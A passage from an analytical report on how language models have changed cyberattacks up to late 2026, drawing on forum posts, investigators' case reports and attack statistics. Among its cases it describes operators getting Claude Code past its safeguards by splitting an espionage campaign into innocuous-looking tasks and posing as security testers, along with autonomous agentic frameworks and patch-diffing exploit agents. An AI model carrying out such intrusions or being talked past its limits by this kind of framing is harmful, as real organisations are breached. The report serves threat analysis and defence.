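| Avoiding detection | Buy malware that works, or learn by trial and error | No good measurement | No good measurement against active defenders |

The forum evidence suggests that members used ChatGPT for coding in place of web searches, shared code and reference sheets. It could already program better than many of them, but this made little difference to someone whose next fraud needed no new code. The systems in the Talos logs are much larger than the scripts members praised in 2024, but they also have larger faults, which an attacker who can't read code may not discover until the attack fails.

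GPT-4 probably helped more attackers with writing than with anything else, because nearly every fraud involves messages and many fraudsters write in a foreign language. The best fraudsters gained less, because by 2024 models' phishing emails had only matched those written by experts. A fraudster who already has a good template may not need a model.

GPT-4 was poorly suited to novices because it planned badly and they can't tell when a plan has gone wrong. An experienced attacker could give it one small step at a time, as successful forum members describe doing. The best current models need much less of this help. However, most of the logs and forum posts come from people using older or weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra, so this evidence may understate what a novice could do with the best model today.

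The biggest change is in finding new flaws. In 2023 a small core of experts was better at this than GPT-4, and everyone else had to wait for the experts to publish or sell their work. A model that reliably finds flaws could let people outside that core find their own. The attackers in these studies show little sign of this. One Chinese-speaking operator in the Talos logs had a model adapt code for a supposedly new flaw in web server software. The code apparently crashed the server repeatedly but never gained control of it.

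Avoiding detection is the hardest skill to compare. About 84% of Anthropic's banned accounts were used to seek help with it, so attackers evidently thought they needed help. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible improvement in hiding malware, but they saw people use models to make fake accounts behave more like humans. These people had practised evading social media companies' filters for years and still did much of the work by hand.

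Two effects pull against each other in all these skills. A novice has the most to gain from a model but makes the poorest use of it, while an expert uses it well but has less to gain. In an invented example, skill runs from 0 to 100, and each attacker closes part of the gap between their own level and the model's:

| Attacker | Own skill | Share of the gap closed | Gain from a model at 70 | Gain from a model at 95 |
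|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 20% | 12 | 17 |
| Semi-skilled | 40 | 70% | 21 | 38.5 |
| Expert | 65 | 90% | 4.5 | 27 |

With the weaker model, the semi-skilled attacker gains the most and the expert hardly benefits, which is roughly what forum members reported in the GPT-4 years. With the stronger model, the expert's gain grows sixfold and exceeds the novice's. This fits Talos's view that advanced attackers now benefit greatly.

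The novice's result depends mainly on how much direction the model needs. If the stronger model let novices close 60% of the gap, they would gain 51 points, more than anyone else. RAND's success with simple prompts suggests that this is possible, but the beginners' complaints on forums suggest that it was not yet common by July 2026.

### Ability without training

Schneier argued on Schneier on Security in July 2026 that long training instils a moral code. He thinks this is why few doctors become murderers and few engineers become terrorists, although many doctors and engineers would know how to kill. If models do give unskilled people real ability, those people may lack that code. He added that they are often outsiders, with no profession whose rules they have to follow.

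Some of Schneier's readers offered other explanations. One thought that medicine and engineering attract people who want to do good, while people who want to hurt others rarely have the patience for years of study. Another pointed out that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous, although the British doctor Harold Shipman, who murdered his patients, still qualified. These objections weaken Schneier's conclusion less than they seem to, because training that keeps dangerous people out also protects the public, and those people can skip it by using a model.

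The comparison with doctors fits computer crime less well, because nobody needs a licence to hack. Collier and colleagues describe forums as places where people learn criminal skills and the underground's values together. Some of those values encourage crime, since members may take pride in breaking the law. An attacker who spent years learning on forums has had plenty of training, but little of the kind Schneier means. Models would remove more restraint from attackers who would otherwise have learned through a university course or a job in security.

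Denial-of-service attacks first became widely known as a form of protest, and small groups later used them for harassment or amusement. Then booters made them available to anyone who could pay, and online gamers began using them to disconnect their opponents. As Schneier would predict, packaging the skill as a service brought in many people who had never learned how the attacks worked. But many of these newcomers had petty aims, and Collier and colleagues describe a shift from rare, very harmful attacks to a mass market.

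This is only partly reassuring. A booter can knock a website offline for a while, but a model that can take over a company's network lets an angry teenager do much more harm. If one newcomer in a thousand wants to cause serious harm, that matters little when the tool is a booter, but with such a model that person could do more damage than the other 999.

The Talos logs can't show whether skill makes people more restrained. Some of the most skilled operators in them did serious harm, but the logs cover only attackers, so they omit all the skilled people who never attacked anyone. A proper test would compare the share of trained people who carry out attacks with the share of untrained people who would do so if they had the same ability, but nobody has either figure.

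## Reported attacks and attack statistics

Logs and forum posts show how attackers use models, but rarely how much damage the attacks cause. Investigators' reports on individual attacks give a better idea of the damage, and let readers consider whether a fixed script on rented machines could have done the model's work. Most of the investigators work for companies that sell AI models, cloud services or security products, and these companies can benefit from the publicity around an alarming attack.

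### A spying campaign run through Claude

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of the targets.

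The operators entered a target, and a scaffold they had built split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to keep.

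In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an attack and exploring the victim's internal systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack. At those rates, one person could supervise six to 120 such attacks at a time.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If people would otherwise have done all of it, the same team could have run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic based its estimate partly on the number and speed of requests, and a model may make thousands where an expert would make a few well-chosen ones. Claude's results also included passwords that didn't work and public information described as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them.

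Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other investigators would need to look for the same attackers. It also did not compare the campaign with the group's earlier work, so nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude.

Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks like this one. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the group behind it was well resourced and skilled enough to build its own scaffold.

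### More than 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking person or small group probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. These firewalls control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network.

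The attacker searched the internet for firewalls with an open management page and tried common passwords. This worked wherever the owner had not required a second login step, so the attacker did not need to exploit any flaw in the firewalls. From the firewalls' settings files, the attacker then got more passwords and a map of the network behind each device.

The attacker used at least two commercial model services. They used one to write most of the tools and plans, including scripts that read the stolen settings files, and the other for help inside a particular network. They once gave the second service a victim's complete network layout, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. In several organisations the attacker broke into the system that manages employees' accounts, and in confirmed cases copied all of its login data. They also targeted backup servers, as ransomware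 gangs often do before they encrypt a victim's files.

Harder attacks mostly failed. The attacker could not compile attack code, work out why an attempt had failed or improvise when the plan didn't fit the network. Their notes list closed ports and software that the victims had already patched. When a network was well protected, they moved on to an easier one. AWS rated their technical ability as low to medium. Arete, a firm that helps companies recover from attacks, concluded that AI can improve efficiency at scale but does not replace skill in exploiting flaws.

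This attacker left their plans, source code and victims' data on an open server, which leaves little doubt that they relied on models. It is less certain how much the models helped. AWS judged that a campaign this large would previously have required a bigger and more skilled team, but it did not compare the campaign with earlier password-guessing campaigns.

### Ten minutes to an administrator account

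In November 2025 an intruder found the access keys to a company's AWS account in a public storage folder. The keys gave only limited rights, but they allowed the intruder to change a small program already running in the account and add code that created new keys with full administrator rights. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*, which summarises an investigation by Sysdig, reports that this took less than ten minutes. The intruder then used 19 identities in the account and began LLMjacking, the theft of model access.

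Sysdig inferred from several traces that the intruder had used a language model. The code the intruder added handled errors thoroughly, as model-written code often does. The intruder also tried to enter AWS accounts that did not exist, including some whose numbers were digits in ascending or descending order, which a model might well invent.

The traces are weaker evidence than the FortiGate attacker's files because none of them shows the intruder asking a model for anything, though HotHardware treats them as confirmation. A person could have left sample account numbers in a script. The speed is also inconclusive, since a prewritten script could have made the same changes in minutes.

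The intruder's skill is equally hard to judge, because they may have known AWS well or used a model to make up for knowing little. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the customer had misconfigured its storage.

### Ready-made frameworks in autumn 2026

The spying group had to build its own scaffold, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download ready-made ones, called agentic offensive frameworks, that were intended for security testing. The best known was Artex. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the FBI issued a warning about it on 13 November. Attackers had used Artex since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Martin adds that the users included criminals and state-sponsored groups, and that Artex was reportedly behind a break-in at the European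 Commission in October. The warning is good evidence that many attackers had adopted Artex, but not of how often their attacks worked.

The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the security firm TrendAI's findings from three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan and left open to the internet. On one server, a framework called CyberStrikeAI divided each attack among 44 agents, which handled everything from scouting to copying data and writing a report. It could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. During a short period in October, it tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, though these organisations were not necessarily breached.

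On another server, a person ran the campaign and a model helped plan it and write tools. The operator got into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land records, emails and Windows passwords. They also looked for other people's AI systems to use cheaply.

The operator of the remaining server, whom TrendAI considered experienced, had run at least six campaigns since January and had used AI only to write tools and scripts. Three servers are too few to establish a pattern, but they give reason not to judge how dangerous attackers are by how much AI they use. TrendAI could not tell which models any of the three operators had used.

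Google's investigators found a more ambitious system on another exposed server. A program called exploit_agent, connected to several models, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix to find the flaw that the fix had removed. It then wrote an attack and ran it against websites that might not have installed the fix. Google had not previously seen attackers fully automate this work.

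The apparent victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. A note in the settings file called the program a "pilot". The server also held stolen data and ordinary password-guessing scripts, so it is unclear how much of the data came from attacks that exploit_agent wrote.

### What a script could have done

| Attack | Work suited to a fixed script | Work that needed a model or a person | Operator's skill |
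|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign | Scanning networks, trying passwords | Finding flaws in each target, writing attack code, judging stolen data | High |
| FortiGate firewalls | Nearly all the first break-ins | Writing the scripts, planning moves inside each network | Low to medium |
| AWS account | Perhaps all of it | Recognising which program to change, if no script already checked for it | Unknown |
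| CyberStrikeAI | Scanning, checking for known weaknesses | Choosing the next step, preparing convincing login pages | Unknown |
| exploit_agent | Collecting fixes, running finished attacks | Finding the flaw behind each fix, writing the attack | Unknown, but able to run a complex system |

The cloud argument fits the firewall campaign best. One rented machine can try common passwords on many devices, and criminals were doing this long before language models existed. The attacker still needed scripts, and the models wrote them. But once a password-guessing script exists, it runs without a model, and the next attacker can copy it. The models saved this attacker the trouble of finding, buying or writing one.

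With exploit_agent, the model has to write a new attack for each security fix, because each fix concerns a different flaw. Running an old script on more machines would not help. Organisations used to have some time to install a fix, because turning it into an attack took time and specialised skill. If a program can write the attack soon after the fix appears, they lose much of that time.

TrendAI's researchers wrote that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". They thought the change was that attackers could now try thousands at once. Rented machines already allowed that when every target was checked for the same weakness. A framework such as CyberStrikeAI can look for several kinds of weakness and decide what to do after getting in, which is a better reason than scale to think that the models mattered.

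Attackers who use simple methods may have models capable of harder ones. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. As Saxe argues, attackers take the easiest route, and a capable model may do the same. Attacks on badly protected organisations are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do against well-protected ones. The FortiGate attacker's repeated failures are more informative, but only about one unskilled person and the models of early 2026.

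### Phishing after ChatGPT

Individual cases can show which attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Phishing was an early test of whether models would increase the number of attacks, because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails for anyone.

In early 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* found no surge in reported attacks. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about as many reports of phishing in 2023 as in 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023, then a sudden drop, after which the numbers were roughly stable. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses.

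If that explanation is right, losing a source of free web addresses affected the number of phishing attacks more than gaining a free way to write emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded in their position paper that writing the emails was probably not what had limited phishing. Their conclusion supports the cloud argument that attackers already had what they needed for bulk attacks, and fits the earlier calculation that tailored emails would not be profitable in bulk spam.

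Herley has suggested that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would have little use for better writing. But attackers may also have been slow to adopt language models, in which case the increase in attacks would come later.

The totals also don't measure the quality of the attacks. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, model-written emails got far more clicks than generic ones, so a gang that switched to them could steal far more without sending more emails. Some victims of a convincing email might never realise they were attacked, so they would not report it.

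### The NCSC's "marked rise"

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026), which is about attacks with agentic offensive frameworks. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding on phishing, which covered the volume of one kind of fraud in the first two years of chatbots, while the NCSC was describing break-ins by agents that could run commands for themselves.

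*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the frameworks in these incidents tried to find and exploit weaknesses in many of an organisation's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some of these attacks disabled systems. Others gave the attacker a foothold in the network, from which a person or an agent could continue the attack.

The NCSC said that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", and that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new. It also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which seems hard to reconcile with the statement about the tools. Martin reports that, compared with people who lacked them, the frameworks worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run on a large scale.

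Both statements can be true because an attacker can do much more with the same tools. For example, a hypothetical company might have 500 pages and services on the internet, one of which exposes a forgotten access key. An attacker who checks 40 of them at random by hand has an 8% chance of finding the key. A framework that uses the same tool to check all 500 will find it. The efficacy uplift is 12.5, although no single check does anything new. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

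An ordinary vulnerability scanner on a rented machine can also check all 500, so supporters of the cloud argument can fairly object to much of the NCSC's list. Scanners were already fast, cheap and thorough within their rules before language models. The NCSC compared the frameworks with human attackers, so its assessment does not show that the frameworks do better than scanners.

Unlike a scanner with fixed rules, the framework can learn from failure. Suppose the forgotten key in the invented company opens a folder that contains a password for the payroll system. The scanner only reports the key, and a person has to act on it. The framework can open the folder, recognise the password and try it on the payroll system. If that fails, it can look for another system where the password might work. Running a thousand copies of the framework might therefore give an attacker several footholds, rather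 than the thousand reports to read that as many scanners would produce.

The NCSC's statement also covers only the "typical" attacker, who already has the tools that the agents run and knows how to use at least some of them. A novice could download the same tools but might not know which to start with, so a framework that chooses and runs them could give that person a new ability. The statement therefore provides little evidence about whether frameworks allow more people to attack.

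One weakness of the frameworks is that they generate a lot of activity that defenders can easily detect. Google's investigators likewise wrote that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be harder to detect, but it believed that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen so far.

The "marked rise" the NCSC described may partly reflect how noisy these attacks are. If attacks with these frameworks are easy to recognise, investigators will label a larger share of them as AI-assisted than of attacks in which someone quietly used a chatbot to write a script. Investigators may also have become better at spotting Artex once they knew what to look for. The phrase doesn't give a number, so nobody can compare the size of the rise with other figures.

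Earlier statements from Britain make it less clear when attacks began to rise. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

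These statements may all be accurate, because AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total stays the same. For example, AI-assisted attacks in Britain could rise from 50 to 200 a month while the total stayed at 1,000, if the same attackers switched from scripts to AI frameworks. Investigators also take weeks to work out what happened in a break-in, so they may not have understood September's attacks until November.

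Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, did expect the total to rise. He said the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

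On 1 December the centre used stronger language, describing "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that this referred to the latest models' success on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Success in a test does not mean that attackers were already doing the same.

### Counts of flaws

In September 2026 Google published an analysis of software flaws. Markovic reports that the numbers of newly disclosed flaws and of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws unknown to defenders) in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. If these exploits appeared independently at the 2025 rate, a month with 22 or more would be extremely rare, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But attackers sometimes combine several flaws in one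 attack, and a few campaigns could account for much of the increase.

Google also found that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, is easy to misread as a claim about attackers' skill. The FortiGate attacker reached victims in more than 55 countries but could not get past well-maintained servers, though a state's hackers might have.

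The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the number rose because many more flaws were recorded. Attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, or about 1,400. The same share of the fewer than 50,000 flaws recorded in 2025 comes to fewer than 700. Attackers therefore had at least twice as many exploited flaws to choose from, which is consistent with Google's finding that flaws and exploits had risen together.

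If models had made flaws much easier to exploit and changed nothing else, attackers should have exploited a larger share of the recorded flaws. The share may have stayed level because many of the new flaws are in obscure software that few attackers care about, or because defenders fixed them quickly. It could still rise, because attackers may not yet have exploited flaws recorded in October or November.

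Using a model to find a new flaw may still take some expertise. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the growing danger to the use of AI "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Less skilled attackers can benefit later, when someone publishes an attack on the flaw or adds it to an attack framework.

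Not all published attacks are real, however. Google described a flood of model-written exploits that supposedly work but don't. Defenders have to test them, and any count that skips this testing will exaggerate the danger.

Counts of exploited flaws are also a poor measure of the number of attacks. An attacker might use one flaw against a single company or against 100,000. The FortiGate campaign compromised more than 600 devices without exploiting any flaw in them, so these counts would not include it.

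### Caseloads after "Black October"

Companies that investigate break-ins have more direct evidence, because each case involves a customer who thinks something has gone wrong. Many in the industry called October 2026 "Black October". Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the results of a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported large increases, but the firms did not all measure the same thing:

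| Firm | Reported change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Three times as many requests to investigate | Not stated |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | About two-thirds more incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period |
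| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos | No change in incidents, 23% more billable hours | October 2025 |
| Huntress | No change in incidents | October 2025 |

The largest increases in the table are based on counts that include calls and requests, which can exaggerate a rise when firms are busy. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as in the whole first half of the year. A company that Sygnia rejected might have called three other firms, each of which would have recorded a request. Counting only completed investigations would avoid this repetition but would leave out victims that nobody had time to help.

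Some of the extra work may not involve attacks. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes staff who faced attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms at once. A company that reads about Black October may also ask for an investigation into something it would have ignored before.

Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 doubted that attackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His firm's caseload had climbed all year, but the growth was in lower-level break-ins, and the number of severe incidents stayed level. This is roughly what one would expect if frameworks mostly helped attackers find neglected weaknesses. At Sophos, however, each incident took about 23% more billable work on average. Its cases may have become more complicated, although a change in the kind of customer could have had the same effect.

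The firms also have different customers, which could explain why some saw no rise. A firm whose customers keep their systems up to date might notice little even if attacks on everyone else had doubled. The firms in the survey sell help against attacks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The dissent from Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress is more persuasive because it goes against that interest.

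In one of Sygnia's cases, an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single anecdote from the head of a security firm, but if it is typical, attackers had begun breaking into companies faster than they could negotiate with them. A language model might help with that if gangs trusted it to negotiate, whereas renting more machines would not.

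Totals of money lost would be even harder to interpret. On 29 October hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, so that month's total would depend heavily on one theft.

### Why totals cannot isolate the model's effect

Suppose the number of reported break-ins really did double. It depends on how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how many of the successes somebody detects and reports. These invented figures show four ways to get from 100 reported break-ins to 200:

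| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Share reported | Reported break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Models make each attempt better | 1,000 | 10 | 4% | 50% | 200 |
| Cheaper machines allow more attempts | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 50% | 200 |
| More people become attackers | 2,000 | 10 | 2% | 50% | 200 |
| Defenders detect every break-in | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 100% | 200 |

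Anyone who sees only the last column cannot tell these situations apart. Several things usually change at once. With 20% more attackers, 30% more attempts from each and 28% better reporting, the total would also double, even if the attacks were no better than before.

Even if we knew which factor had changed, we would not know why. The number of attackers could rise because novices can download Artex for free, or because more people turn to crime after losing their jobs. The number of attempts could rise because agents work all night, or because machines become cheaper. AI could also raise the count without helping attackers, if defenders use models to detect more break-ins.

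Totals can also hide a real effect. If models doubled attackers' success rate while better defences halved it, the number of break-ins would not change, although without models it would have fallen by half.

The order of events in 2026 is some evidence that the frameworks caused the increase in attacks. The FBI traced attacks with Artex back to at least August, the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise from September, and many investigators had an exceptional October. Cheaper computing is a less likely cause of such a sudden change, because attackers had already had plenty of cheap machines for years.

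But attackers also had many more known flaws to exploit in the same months. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. News of these events probably made companies more alert. A framework also combines a model with ordinary hacking tools and new software, so even a perfect match in timing could not show how much of the increase came from the model.

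Investigators could narrow down the explanations by recording how each attacker got in, whether the attacker used a framework and how large the victim was, then comparing these records with cases from before the frameworks appeared. If Carlini and colleagues are right that models make obscure software and neglected victims worth attacking, the share of attacks on such targets should rise even if the total does not.

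Running identical decoy servers every month and monitoring them in the same way would help with the problem of detection, because changes in reporting could not affect the count of attacks. Researchers could also distinguish attackers that repeat the same commands after a failure from those that try something new. A skilled person can adapt too, but probably not within seconds on hundreds of servers at once.
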